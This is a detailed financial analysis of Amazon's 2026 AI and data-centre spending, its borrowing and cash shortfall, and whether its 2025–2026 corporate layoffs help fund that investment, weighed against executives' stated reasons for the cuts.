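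The jobs cut in October may not have involved answering customers. Reporters named the teams affected but didn't say what the laid-off staff did, and a corporate customer service team also includes people who write policies, analyse complaints or manage suppliers. A better chatbot would affect their jobs less directly.

The evidence on seller support has a similar gap. In September 2025, Amazon expanded its Seller Assistant from a tool that answered questions into an agent that can warn a seller about slow-moving stock and prepare a response. This probably prevents some requests for help. But sellers need a person when Amazon suspends their account by mistake or two companies dispute a listing, and AI-written listings could lead to more of these cases.

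AI use at Amazon is best documented in retail engineering. The weekly target, the incidents of March 2026 and Terkowitz's memo all show engineers in Stores using AI in their daily work, and Terkowitz expects AI to be "at the center of software engineering practice". Tools this widely used probably affect how many engineers managers request, but Terkowitz's memo, which encourages engineers to learn the tools, contains no estimate of how many engineers Amazon needs. Amazon could also keep every engineer and still benefit from AI if teams that finish their work sooner take on projects they had to postpone.

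## What the $220 billion is spent on

The $220 billion is Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 across the whole company. Jassy told investors in July that most of it would support AWS and AI, according to Statementdog's transcript of the call, *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) notes that the total also includes robots, chips and satellites. Headlines that present it as AI spending are therefore only partly right.

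Amazon has not published a breakdown, so "most" could mean $120 billion or $200 billion. The AI share is even harder to work out, because AWS also buys equipment for ordinary computing and storage. Outside AWS, there is evidence of projects but not of how much they cost. Amazon planned to more than double its fleet of warehouse robotic arms in 2026, and by July it had nearly 400 internet satellites in orbit.

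The figure also leaves out some of what Amazon spends on AI, including researchers' salaries, electricity and rent for data centres, and the money it put into Anthropic.

### From $128 billion to $220 billion

Amazon's capital spending was $128 billion in 2025, slightly more than the roughly $125 billion it had forecast that October, according to Statementdog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. When Amazon announced its $200 billion plan in February 2026, it cited strong demand for its existing services and "seminal opportunities" in AI, chips, robotics and satellites.

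ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates* (2026) reports that Jassy attributed July's increase mainly to the higher cost of memory chips. Any part of the extra $20 billion that covers higher prices buys no extra computing power. Amazon also cannot pass all of this cost on to customers. Jassy said that customers with existing contracts keep their agreed prices and that only new contracts reflect the higher costs.

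Amazon left its $220 billion estimate unchanged on 29 October, and Jassy forecast "meaningfully more in 2027" (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). Amazon spent $43.2 billion in the first quarter (MarketBeat, *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*), $53.1 billion in the second, and $75.9 billion in the third (鲍, 2026, *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, which includes a Chinese translation of the October call). That total of $172.2 billion leaves about $48 billion for the fourth quarter, over a third less than in the third. Such a drop is possible because payments for large equipment orders can bunch together. But with spending due to rise again in 2027, the final figure for 2026 could easily exceed $220 billion.

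### From a building site to a customer's bill

Suppose Amazon starts work on a data centre in January 2027. It pays first for the land, the power supply and the building. On Jassy's timetable, the site would open and the first servers would go in about two years later, around January 2029. Amazon would buy the servers and networking equipment a few months before that, in the second half of 2028. It could start charging customers once the machines were installed.

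In Amazon's 2026 letter to shareholders, Jassy wrote that the company pays for components 6 to 24 months before it bills customers, depending on the component. He expected much of AWS's 2026 spending to bring in sales only in 2027 and 2028.

The slowest stage is getting a building with enough electricity. In July 2025, Jassy said power was the biggest constraint on AWS and chips were an occasional one. AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity in 2025, roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors, and it expects to have twice its 2025 capacity by the end of 2027. The memory prices suggest that components have since become scarcer too, but Amazon can fill a finished building quickly. Jassy said in October that AWS was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or around 6,200 a day.

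Amazon could avoid some of this spending by renting capacity from neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Jassy told analysts that a cloud provider renting from neoclouds has an operating margin about 35 percentage points lower than one that leases data centres for the long term. AWS's margin was 39% in the third quarter, so a 35-point drop would remove nearly all its operating profit.

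A data centre should last more than 30 years, long enough to house at least five generations of servers. Amazon expects each generation to last five to six years and to earn back its cost in a little under three, as $100 worth of servers would if it brought in $34 a year after running costs.

| Working life of the servers | Total earned | Left after paying for the servers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $102 | $2 |
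| 4 years | $136 | $36 |
| 5 years | $170 | $70 |
| 6 years | $204 | $104 |

The amount in the last column also has to cover the building and any interest. There is plenty for both if the servers last six years, but almost nothing if they last only three. The example assumes that income stays level, so it overstates income if customers pay less for old chips.

### Nvidia's chips and Amazon's own

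Nvidia makes most of the world's AI chips, and Jassy said in October 2025 that Amazon buys "a lot of Nvidia", according to CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation*. Amazon also designs its own AI chip, Trainium, and a general-purpose processor, Graviton. AI work needs both kinds, because agents run most of their tools, such as searches and tests, on general-purpose processors.

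Trainium is used both for training models and for inference, which means running finished models. Bedrock, the AWS service that gives customers access to models from many companies, runs most of its inference on Trainium. Inference now brings in well over half of AWS's AI revenue.

Jassy wrote in the shareholder letter that the second version of Trainium gave about 30% better performance for the money than comparable chips of the type Nvidia sells. At that rate, work that would cost $100 on the other chips costs about $77 on Trainium. The third version improves on the second by 30% to 40%, although Nvidia's chips have also improved. These are Amazon's own comparisons, but customers have reserved nearly all of the third version, which suggests they find the price attractive.

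Jassy expects Trainium to save Amazon tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending once it is used at scale. Customers can currently use Trainium only by renting it from AWS, but Amazon plans to start selling the chips for use elsewhere at the end of 2027. Amazon has not disclosed how much of the $220 billion goes to Nvidia.

### AWS's orders and growth forecasts

AWS's growth has accelerated for six quarters in a row. The backlog in the table below is the value of services that customers have contracted for but Amazon has not yet delivered.

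| Quarter | AWS sales | Growth from a year earlier | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $33.0 billion | 20.2% | $200 billion |
| Fourth, 2025 | $35.6 billion | 24% | $244 billion |
| First, 2026 | $37.6 billion | 28% | $364 billion |
| Second, 2026 | $42.2 billion | 36.7% | $496 billion |
| Third, 2026 | $46.0 billion | 39.3% | $578 billion |

Jassy gave the latest backlog on the October call, as 鲍 reports. The $244 billion figure comes from Statementdog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. The $364 billion figure is the least certain and comes from Belcourt's notes on the first-quarter call. According to those notes, the figure excluded a new Anthropic contract worth more than $100 billion. That contract probably accounts for most of the $132 billion increase in the following quarter.

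Amazon projects that AWS's sales will grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Two years of 40% growth would raise annual sales from the current rate of $184 billion to about $361 billion. Jassy also thinks AWS could reach $1 trillion a year within five to ten years, which would require growth of about 40% a year for five years or about 18% a year for ten.

The backlog alone does not support these forecasts. Spread evenly over five years, the $578 billion would bring in about $116 billion a year, less than AWS already earns, and some of the contracts run longer than five years. AWS also depends on pay-as-you-go customers and on contracts it has yet to sign. More encouragingly for the next two years, Jassy said in July that customers had already reserved most of the capacity Amazon is adding in 2027 and quite a bit of what it plans for 2028.

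### How much depends on Anthropic and OpenAI

Jassy compares demand for AI to a barbell. At one end, AI laboratories use "gobs and gobs of compute", and a few applications such as ChatGPT have been very successful. At the other, businesses use AI to save money, for example by automating customer service. The middle is the software that businesses already run, most of which uses little AI so far. Jassy expects the middle to become the largest part of the market, but for now AWS's AI business relies heavily on the laboratories.

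Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on AWS between May 2026 and April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, as Herrera (2026) reports in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*. Anthropic pays only as Amazon delivers the capacity, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. OpenAI has committed more than $100 billion.

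The two commitments total at least $210 billion. That is about 36% of the backlog if Amazon counts both in full and had delivered little of either by September. Amazon describes the backlog as diversified but does not publish each customer's share. Both laboratories have also committed to using Trainium for several years, so Amazon's chip business depends partly on the same two customers.

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and promised up to $15 billion more, with its stake capped at 12%, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI.

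Critics call such deals circular because Amazon invests in Anthropic, Anthropic spends the cash on AWS, and those orders help to justify more data centres. Amazon's profit can also rise when other investors value Anthropic more highly. Chain Drug Review reported that gains outside Amazon's normal operations, mainly on its Anthropic stake, added $53.4 billion to its pre-tax profit in the second quarter of 2026.

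Even if Anthropic spent Amazon's full $33 billion investment on AWS, it would cover only 30% of Anthropic's $110 billion contract. Amazon's investment in OpenAI could cover as much as half of OpenAI's contract. The rest has to come from other investors or from customers. Cloud marketplaces, where businesses buy Anthropic's models through companies such as Amazon, supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026).

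The more serious risk is that a laboratory cannot pay, even if its contract requires payment regardless of use. Anthropic has promised its suppliers of computing power at least $389.9 billion in total, so AWS would be competing with other creditors if Anthropic's sales fell short.

### Whether Amazon is building too much

Herrera reports that any sign of a slowdown scares investors who fear an AI bubble. If demand grew more slowly than Amazon expects, the company could be left with half-empty buildings and ageing chips. Amazon attributes most of the increase in its capital spending to AI, but in July AI services were bringing in just over $25 billion a year, about 15% of AWS's sales. This gap exists partly because Amazon pays for data centres long before they earn anything. AI customers also buy ordinary computing and storage, which Amazon does not count as AI revenue.

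Jassy wrote in the shareholder letter that Amazon was not spending the money "on a hunch". He said customers had already made commitments for a "substantial portion" of AWS's 2026 capital spending, but did not say how much. In July he added that Amazon buys servers only a few months before it uses them, so it can stop buying them if demand weakens. This reduces the risk of overspending on servers but not on buildings, which Amazon has to start two years ahead. If demand weakens, Amazon could still use a building later, but it would already have paid for it.

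Sceptics also doubt that AI chips will stay useful for as long as companies assume. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, argued that technology companies were spreading the cost of AI servers over too many years, given that Nvidia releases new products every two to three years. Amazon had cut the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five at the start of 2025, citing the pace of change in AI.

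An old chip can still earn money after a better one appears if customers want to rent it. Amazon commits most of its AI capacity under contracts of at least five years, and Jassy said in October that short-term use of the previous generation of Trainium was selling for more than in the first half of the year. This is evidence that older chips aren't losing value quickly, but capacity was scarce and customers had little choice. Prices for old chips could fall quickly once supply catches up.

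Amazon is unlikely to have built too much for 2026 or 2027. Jassy expects demand to exceed capacity in both years (Fortune, 2026), and customers are taking new chips almost as fast as AWS installs them. The buildings Amazon starts now are a bigger risk because they will need customers from about 2028 until the 2050s.

### Permanent jobs in data centres

A data centre needs few people once it is running. In 2024 the legislative audit commission in Virginia, the state with the most data centres, reported that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contractors. As many as 1,500 people work on the site at the height of construction.

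The permanent staff replace failed servers and cables, maintain the electrical and cooling systems, and guard the site. Amazon usually builds several data centres together, so it promises more jobs in its announcements than a single data centre would provide.

| State | Announced | Planned investment | Jobs promised | Jobs per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | January 2024 | $10 billion | 1,000 | 100 |
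| Indiana | April 2024 | $11 billion | 1,000 | 91 |
| Pennsylvania | June 2025 | $20 billion | 1,250 | 63 |
| North Carolina | June 2025 | $10 billion | 500 | 50 |

These four plans average 74 promised jobs per $1 billion. At that rate, the full $220 billion would create about 16,000 jobs, roughly half the number of office jobs Amazon cut in its two large rounds. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the money replaces old servers in buildings that already have staff.

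In October Amazon promised more than $1 billion over five years to communities around its data centres, partly for job training. The training may help local people qualify as technicians, but it will do little for a software developer or product manager who has lost a job in Seattle.

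## How the spending is financed and what job cuts contribute

Amazon's businesses brought in slightly more cash than the company spent on property and equipment over the twelve months to March 2026. In the twelve months to September, they brought in $168.3 billion, Amazon reported, but net purchases of property and equipment were about $210.7 billion. Free cash flow was therefore negative $42.4 billion.

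| Twelve months to | Cash from operations | Net purchases of property and equipment | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $130.7 billion | $115.9 billion | $14.8 billion |
| December 2025 | $139.5 billion | $128.3 billion | $11.2 billion |
| March 2026 | $148.5 billion | $147.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| June 2026 | $161.4 billion | $169.0 billion | –$7.6 billion |
| September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | –$42.4 billion |

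Free cash flow had been $38.2 billion in 2024, according to Amazon's *AMZN Q4 2025 Earnings Release*. Cash from operations grew by 29% in the year to September 2026, but purchases grew by 82%.

The 2025 Tax Act reduced the outflow by letting companies deduct the full price of equipment from taxable income in the year they buy it. At the federal rate of 21%, a $100 server saves $21 of tax in the first year, instead of $4.20 in each of five years. edgar.tools' *Income Taxes* shows that Amazon's cash tax payments fell from $12.3 billion in 2024 to $8.3 billion in 2025, and Amazon says the act significantly reduced them. Much of the tax saved is only postponed, because Amazon cannot deduct the same server again later.

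Free cash flow also leaves out the cost of equipment until Amazon pays for it. The value of equipment that Amazon had received but not yet paid for rose by $17.0 billion in the twelve months to March 2026, according to Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its official first-quarter report.

### Borrowing in 2026

Amazon held $123.0 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of 2025, enough to cover a $42.4 billion shortfall. It borrowed instead, and in the first quarter it borrowed much more than it needed at the time.

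| First quarter of 2026 | Cash |
|---|---|
| Cash from operations | $26.0 billion |
| Net purchases of property and equipment | –$43.2 billion |
| Acquisitions and investments in other companies | –$15.4 billion |
| Shortfall | –$32.6 billion |
| New borrowing, minus repayments | $52.8 billion |
| Added to reserves | $20.2 billion |

Nearly all of the $15.4 billion was an investment in OpenAI. Free cash flow excludes such investments, so it understates how much cash Amazon's AI plans require. Amazon has promised OpenAI another $35 billion if certain conditions are met.

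The borrowing continued after March.

| 2026 | Type of borrowing | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | long-term debt, including €14.5 billion of bonds | $53.4 billion |
| June | Canadian-dollar bonds | C$14 billion (about $10 billion) |
| June | bank loan led by Citigroup | $17.5 billion |
| July | bonds in eight parts | $25 billion |
| September | sterling bonds | £4.25 billion ($5.8 billion) |
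| December | convertible notes | $13 billion |

The total is about $125 billion if Amazon draws the whole bank loan. The Canadian sale was the largest ever in that currency, according to *Amazon raises C$14 billion in record Canadian dollar bond sale* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first-ever sterling bond sale* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the September sale was Amazon's first in sterling. Selling bonds in several currencies gives Amazon access to more lenders.

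Lenders are showing some signs of becoming less eager. In July investors ordered 2.5 times as many bonds as Amazon was selling, compared with 3.2 times in March, according to 金融界's *亚马逊拟发行130亿美元可转债，为互联网泡沫以来首次* (2026). Bank of America called the July bonds the worst-performing new debt from a large cloud company since Meta's $30 billion sale in October 2025. Amazon told bankers in July that it did not intend to borrow again in 2026, but it did so in September and December.

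The December notes are Amazon's first convertible debt since 2000. Holders can exchange each $1,000 of notes for 2.9306 Amazon shares, which is worth doing only if the share price rises above $341.23, 30% more than the $262.48 closing price on the day of the sale. Investors accept interest of only 0.75% a year in return for this chance of a gain (Newsroom America, *Amazon Prices $13 Billion of 0.75% Convertible Senior Notes Due 2030*, 2026).

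The borrowing costs Amazon more than the 0.75% interest rate. Amazon is spending $1.385 billion of the proceeds on capped calls, options that limit how much a conversion would dilute existing shareholders. After that and the sale's expenses, it has about $11.6 billion to use. If the share price stays below $341.23, the options expire worthless and Amazon repays $13 billion in January 2030. In that case, the borrowing costs about 4.6% a year, including the options.

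Amazon has also arranged to borrow up to $80 billion against the value of hardware it buys. It can draw on this facility from early 2027 to the third quarter of 2028, according to 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)继续为AI支出输血* (2026), and the lenders get a claim on some of the equipment. AWS head Matt Garman said in connection with the facility that Amazon was working with partners to balance some of its cash flow while it expanded so quickly.

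### Leases and promises to pay

A company that leases a data centre pays rent each year instead of a large sum at the start. The rent on most of Amazon's leases reduces its cash from operations, so leasing still lowers free cash flow but spreads the effect over many years. Amazon paid $15.8 billion on these leases in the twelve months to March 2026. It had also signed leases worth $106.3 billion that had not yet begun, so much of the cost of its expansion has yet to appear in free cash flow.

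*Amazon takes on $17.5B in new debt* (Stanciuc, 2026) put Amazon's total debt at more than $225 billion in June, a figure that seems to include leases. Amazon's long-term debt was $119.1 billion at the end of March, up from $65.6 billion three months earlier. Adding $104.9 billion of lease liabilities gives $224 billion.

Amazon's total commitments are larger still, at $883 billion at the end of September, 36% more than three months earlier and over twice as much as a year earlier. This includes debt and all future interest on it, leases that have not begun, and contracts to buy electricity and equipment. Most of it is not due soon. Of the $569 billion committed by March, 59% was payable after 2030. But Amazon would owe the money even if demand for AI fell, whereas it can change its payroll within months.

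### How much cash the job cuts save

Amazon does not publish the average cost of a corporate employee. In their 2024 forecast, Morgan Stanley's analysts assumed that a manager cost $200,000 to $350,000 a year. For the jobs Amazon has cut, $250,000 a year, including shares and benefits, is a reasonable assumption, since many belonged to engineers and others who did not manage anyone. The top of the analysts' range is probably too high, especially for staff in India.

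The table compares a full year's saving with the $220 billion of capital spending planned for 2026, which is about $600 million a day, or $25 million an hour.

| Assumed yearly cost per job | Saving from 1,000 jobs | Equivalent capital spending | Saving from 30,000 jobs | Equivalent capital spending | Share of $220 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $0.20 billion | 8 hours | $6.0 billion | 10 days | 2.7% |
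| $250,000 | $0.25 billion | 10 hours | $7.5 billion | 12 days | 3.4% |
| $350,000 | $0.35 billion | 14 hours | $10.5 billion | 17 days | 4.8% |

Amazon cut fewer than 1,000 jobs in Stores in October 2026. If the number was about 690, as the Washington filing suggests, a year's savings would cover about seven hours of the company's capital spending. At any plausible level of pay, this round of cuts is not a significant source of money for data centres.

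The saving from cutting 30,000 jobs is large in absolute terms, but Amazon's net purchases rose by $94.8 billion in a single year. Cutting all 350,000 corporate jobs, at $250,000 each, would save $87.5 billion, which is less than that increase.

Part of the $7.5 billion is share-based pay rather than cash. Amazon's share-based pay came to $19.8 billion in the twelve months to March 2026, or about $57,000 per corporate employee if that group received nearly all of it. On that assumption, each job costs about $193,000 a year in cash, and cutting 30,000 jobs saves $5.8 billion a year in cash.

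Amazon saved even less in 2026 itself. If everyone had 90 days of paid notice, the 14,000 people in the first large round left the payroll in late January and the 16,000 in the second left in late April. On that schedule, Amazon saved about $6.0 billion in pay during the year, of which about $4.6 billion was cash. All these figures assume that Amazon did not refill the jobs or spend the money on other hires, although it said it would keep hiring in some areas.

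The job cuts save $5.8 billion in cash over a full year, which is 14% of the $42.4 billion cash shortfall and a much smaller share of the whole budget. But the shortfall grew by $34.8 billion between June and September, six times the annual saving.

### What the cuts cost first

Amazon recorded the first large severance charge before announcing any of the 30,000 job cuts. Its results for July to September 2025 included $1.8 billion of estimated severance, mainly for what Amazon called "planned role eliminations". Accounting rules require a company to record such a cost once it is probable and the company can estimate it, which can be before it tells employees. The $730 million charge in the following quarter brought the total to $2.53 billion.

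If those two charges covered only the 30,000 jobs, they averaged about $84,000 a job, or 17 to 18 weeks' pay at $250,000 a year. Only someone with nearly nine years at Amazon would receive that much under the severance formula that one laid-off employee described on Reddit. The charges therefore probably also include some of the pay during the notice period, though benefits and more generous terms in other countries could have raised the average too.

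At a saving of $7.5 billion a year, Amazon recovers the $2.53 billion in charges in about four months. If the charges leave out the 90 days of notice, during which many employees are paid without working, the payback takes about seven months from the day employees are notified. If each job costs a lower $200,000 a year, the four-month payback lengthens to five months. Job cuts are therefore a slow way to fund spending due this quarter, but they recover their cost well within a year.

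Amazon mentions no severance charge in its summary of third-quarter 2026 results. At the same $84,000 a job, the October cut would cost less than $84 million, or 0.3% of that quarter's operating income, so Amazon would have little reason to mention it.

The earlier charges also exaggerate the growth in profit. Third-quarter operating income rose 61%, from $17.4 billion in 2025 to $28.1 billion in 2026. But the 2025 figure included both the severance and a $2.5 billion settlement over Prime subscriptions with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency. Without those charges, operating income in the 2025 quarter would have been $21.7 billion, and the increase would have been about 29%.

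| Third quarter | 2025 as reported | 2025 without the two charges | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating income | $17.4 billion | $21.7 billion | $28.1 billion |
| Operating income as a share of sales | 9.7% | 12.0% | 13.9% |

Amazon's profitability improved, but about 40% of the reported increase came from the absence of these charges. The severance lowered profit in 2025, and the salaries that Amazon no longer pays raised it in 2026, so both made the increase larger.

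### The larger effect on profit

Job cuts help Amazon's profit more than its cash, because each dollar saved on pay offsets a year's depreciation on several dollars' worth of servers. Borrowing can pay for servers, but it doesn't increase operating income.

How much depreciation the job cuts offset depends on how long Amazon expects its servers to last. Amazon raised its estimate from five years to six in 2024, then returned to five for some servers in 2025, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* show that the shorter estimate added $1.4 billion to depreciation in 2025, without any new equipment. That equals the yearly cost of 5,600 jobs at $250,000 each.

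The best argument that the job cuts and the AI spending are connected is that the savings offset more server spending in reported profit than in cash. A saving of $7.5 billion a year offsets the annual depreciation on $37.5 billion of servers with a five-year life, or $45 billion with a six-year life, but it pays for only $7.5 billion of servers a year in cash.

But the advantage shrinks if Amazon keeps buying equipment. Suppose it spends $220 billion every year, all on equipment that lasts five years, and takes a full year's depreciation in the year of purchase.

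| Year | Depreciation on these purchases | Share offset by $7.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $44 billion | 17% |
| 2 | $88 billion | 9% |
| 3 | $132 billion | 6% |
| 4 | $176 billion | 4% |
| 5 | $220 billion | 3% |

Actual depreciation will rise more slowly, because buildings last for decades and Amazon does not start to depreciate them until they are ready to use. But continued purchases will still add more depreciation each year, while a single round of job cuts saves a fixed amount each year. To keep offsetting the same share of depreciation, Amazon would have to keep cutting jobs or find other savings.

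A full year's payroll saving from cutting the 30,000 jobs would add about $1.9 billion to operating income each quarter. That would offset half of the recent increase in depreciation and similar charges, which also include video and music costs and rose by $15.1 billion to $70.4 billion in the twelve months to March 2026. Without the one-off charges, Amazon's third-quarter operating income rose by $6.4 billion, so the job cuts could account for as much as 30% of the improvement. Their contribution was smaller if Amazon spent part of the saving on new staff.

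The saving of $7.5 billion a year could also cover the interest on $150 billion of debt, at an assumed rate of 5%. That is more than everything Amazon borrowed in 2026. The saving would not repay the loans themselves, but most of those repayments are far off, and some of Amazon's bonds do not fall due until 2064.

### How investors reacted

Amazon's shares fell 4.3% in normal trading on 29 October 2026, closing at $243.79 before the company published its results, according to 정 (2026) in *아마존, 실적 부진⋯AI 투자 부담에 시간외 주가 7% 급락*. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, also dropped that day, after it reported weaker growth than analysts expected and a larger cash outflow the evening before. After Amazon's results came out, its shares fell by another 5% at first, as Herrera reported, and later by more than 7%.

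Investors were worried about how fast Amazon was using up its cash, according to D'Innocenzio. The outflow had grown to more than five times the $7.6 billion reported three months earlier. Investors also had other reasons to sell. Analysts had expected earnings of $1.97 a share and advertising sales of $20.82 billion, but Amazon reported $1.89 and $19.64 billion. Its forecast of operating income for the holiday quarter was also lower than analysts had hoped. Nobody can tell from the share price how much of the fall was due to AI spending.

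By 1 December the shares had recovered to $262.48, nearly 8% above their close on 29 October, although Amazon had not reduced its spending plan.

Amazon's two large rounds of job cuts suggest that the stock market does not reliably reward companies that cut jobs while they invest in AI, although some commentators think it rewards them. Amazon announced the first round on 28 October 2025 and reported unexpectedly fast AWS growth two days later, and its shares rose by almost 10% the day after that report. It announced the second round on 28 January 2026. On 5 February it announced a $200 billion spending plan, which was much larger than analysts had expected, and the shares fell by more than 5% the next day.

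Amazon was cutting jobs and raising its AI spending both times, but its shares moved in opposite directions. News about AWS growth and the size of the spending plan seems to have mattered much more than the layoffs. The job cuts might still have helped the shares a little each time. Reuters had reported both rounds before Amazon announced them, so the share price could already have reflected any benefit.

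Research on layoffs gives little support to the idea that investors automatically reward them. Henry Farber and Kevin Hallock, in *The Changing Relationship between Job Loss Announcements and Stock Prices* (2009), studied announcements by large American companies between 1970 and 1999. Share prices reacted slightly negatively on average, though less so towards the end of the period. A layoff should lower costs, but it may also reveal that business is worse than investors thought. The study period ended long before the AI boom, and investors may see a layoff differently when a company is clearly growing.

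The October 2026 cut is too small to test the claim. Suppose it saves $250 million a year forever, or just under $200 million after tax. If investors want a return of 8% a year, that saving is worth about $2.5 billion, or 23 cents on a share that costs more than $240. The share price ordinarily moves by many times that amount in a day.

### Whether the layoffs pay for AI

Sky Canaves, an analyst at the research company eMarketer, told Reuters in October 2025 that Amazon was under short-term pressure to offset its long-term investment in AI infrastructure. Canaves also thought AI had made Amazon's office teams productive enough to allow a large reduction in staff. These explanations are compatible, since a company short of cash has more reason to look for jobs that AI has made unnecessary.

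Canaves's point about pressure is strongest as an argument about profit. Managers can do little about depreciation once they have bought the servers, so they have to find savings elsewhere, and payroll is one of the few large costs they can reduce within a year. A manager in Stores could therefore face a tighter budget because of data centres that Stores does not use. The AI spending could have caused the job cuts even if nobody at Amazon transferred the saved salaries to AWS.

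Amazon has not depended on layoffs to pay its suppliers. It raised its spending plan by $20 billion in July 2026 without announcing another large round of layoffs. To cover that increase from payroll, it would have had to cut about 80,000 jobs. It also had its highest operating margin ever in the quarter before the October 2026 cut, so it was not trying to rescue its profit. It cut 27,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023, when AI spending was far below its present level, which shows that Amazon makes large cuts for other reasons too. Jassy has denied a financial motive for the October 2025 round.

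If Amazon had kept all 30,000 people, it would have needed about $4.6 billion more cash in 2026, before subtracting the severance it would have avoided. It raised more than that in September by selling sterling bonds, so it could have covered the amount by borrowing. These figures don't show whether executives cut the jobs to pay for AI, because Amazon does not earmark savings for specific purchases.

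## The reasons Amazon has given for the cuts

Amazon's finances aren't enough to establish why it cut the jobs, so its executives' explanations matter. Since June 2025, they have cited AI, layers of management and fast hiring during the pandemic as reasons for job cuts, and some of their statements seem to contradict each other.

### From the June 2025 memo to the January 2026 message

On 17 June 2025, four months before the first large round of cuts, Jassy sent staff a memo about generative AI, which Amazon published the same day. He expected Amazon to need fewer people in some existing jobs and more in other kinds. He said the net effect was hard to predict, but he expected efficiency gains from AI to "reduce our total corporate workforce" in the next few years. He also planned new AI agents for every business unit and for administrative functions such as human resources and finance.

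A Reuters report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) attributed the first round of cuts, on 28 October, to two other causes, Amazon's over-hiring during the pandemic and its wish to limit costs.

Galetti gave different reasons in the staff message that Amazon published that day. She wrote that the company was removing layers and bureaucracy and moving resources to its "biggest bets", which she did not name. To explain why a company that was doing well would cut jobs, she wrote that AI was helping companies innovate much faster, so Amazon had to be leaner to move quickly. She did not write that AI was doing the work of the 14,000 people.

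Two days later, on an earnings call, Jassy answered a question about headcount by saying the cuts were "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". He attributed them to culture, by which he seems to have meant the way Amazon makes decisions, not the character of the people it laid off. In the longer quotation in Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025), he went on to say that after several years of fast growth "you end up with a lot more layers". That quotation doesn't support the reading in Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs*, that the employees were a poor cultural fit.

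Both headlines also left out "not right now at least". Those words keep the remark consistent with the June memo's forecast that AI would later reduce the workforce.

In the January 2026 message, which Amazon also published, Galetti repeated the point about layers and did not mention AI. She came closest when she referred to "a world that's changing faster than ever".

### Bezos's interviews and the statements about structure

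Bezos has denied the connection with AI more firmly than Jassy has. In May 2026 he told CNBC (2026) that people fearful about AI were "dead wrong". According to Benzinga's *Bezos*, he also told the channel that Amazon had made no AI-related layoffs.

Fox News broadcast another interview with Bezos on 7 October 2026, the day Amazon confirmed the Stores cut. Mullick (2026) reports in *Jeff Bezos says AI could enable three-day workweeks* that when the presenter, Bret Baier, raised the earlier cuts, Bezos attributed them to the pandemic, when online shopping surged and Amazon hired quickly to keep up. In Free Press Journal's account, pandemic hiring was only part of the reason. Neither article quotes him on this point, so it is unclear whether he meant pandemic hiring as the whole explanation. His answer was about the earlier cuts, so it does not explain the one in Stores.

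The spokesperson's statements about team structure in October and December 2026 are consistent with almost any explanation for the cuts. Brad Glasser added in December that Amazon wanted teams "best set up to move fast", but this does little to narrow the possible reasons.

### The reported denial in December 2026

*Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame* (Grace L., 2026), an article on the entertainment site Baller Alert, reports that Amazon was "making a point" of saying AI had nothing to do with the December cuts. The article quotes Glasser at length, but none of the quotes mention AI. Neither do the quotes in KIRO 7's report, which is based on the station's own exchange with Amazon.

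The denial probably comes from a qualified remark Jassy made in October 2025 about a different round of cuts. The article makes a similar mistake when it reports that Amazon described the December layoffs as part of cuts it had already announced. According to KIRO 7, Amazon was referring to the 95 Washington jobs in the November filing.

Other journalists drew the opposite conclusion from the same statement. In *'We've made a difficult decision'*, Nair (2026) writes that Amazon is reshaping its teams while it shifts its focus towards AI, but the spokesperson did not connect the two either.

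### What the four explanations predict

The statements and the news reports contain four explanations, which predict different patterns of job cuts.

| Explanation | Timing | Units | Job levels | Later hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too many layers | soon after Jassy's message of September 2024, ending once the layers are gone | across the company | mostly managers | few new managers |
| Too much hiring in the pandemic | soon after the boom ended in 2022, then fewer | those that grew fastest with online shopping | levels that grew fastest | little in the same jobs |
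| AI doing the work | more cuts as AI tools improve | those with the most routine computer work | mostly junior jobs | few people for automated tasks, more AI specialists |
| A need for money | when spending outruns the cash coming in | the least profitable first | the most expensive jobs | little outside the company's priorities |

The predictions overlap, and Amazon does not publish its office hiring by unit or level, so the last column is the hardest to check.

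Amazon's explanation that it was removing layers of management fits the timing fairly well. Jassy announced that effort a year before the first large round, and both large rounds reached most of the company. The explanation fits the levels of the jobs cut much less well, because software developers were the largest group in the Washington filings. By the earlier estimate, extra cuts to managers could account for an eighth to a fifth of the 30,000 jobs.

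The timing of the two large rounds of cuts fits a need for money, because capital spending was climbing. The small cuts in autumn 2026 do not fit that explanation, because Amazon's cash shortfall grew sharply in the third quarter. AWS also lost jobs in both large rounds, although a company short of money would be expected to protect its most profitable segment.

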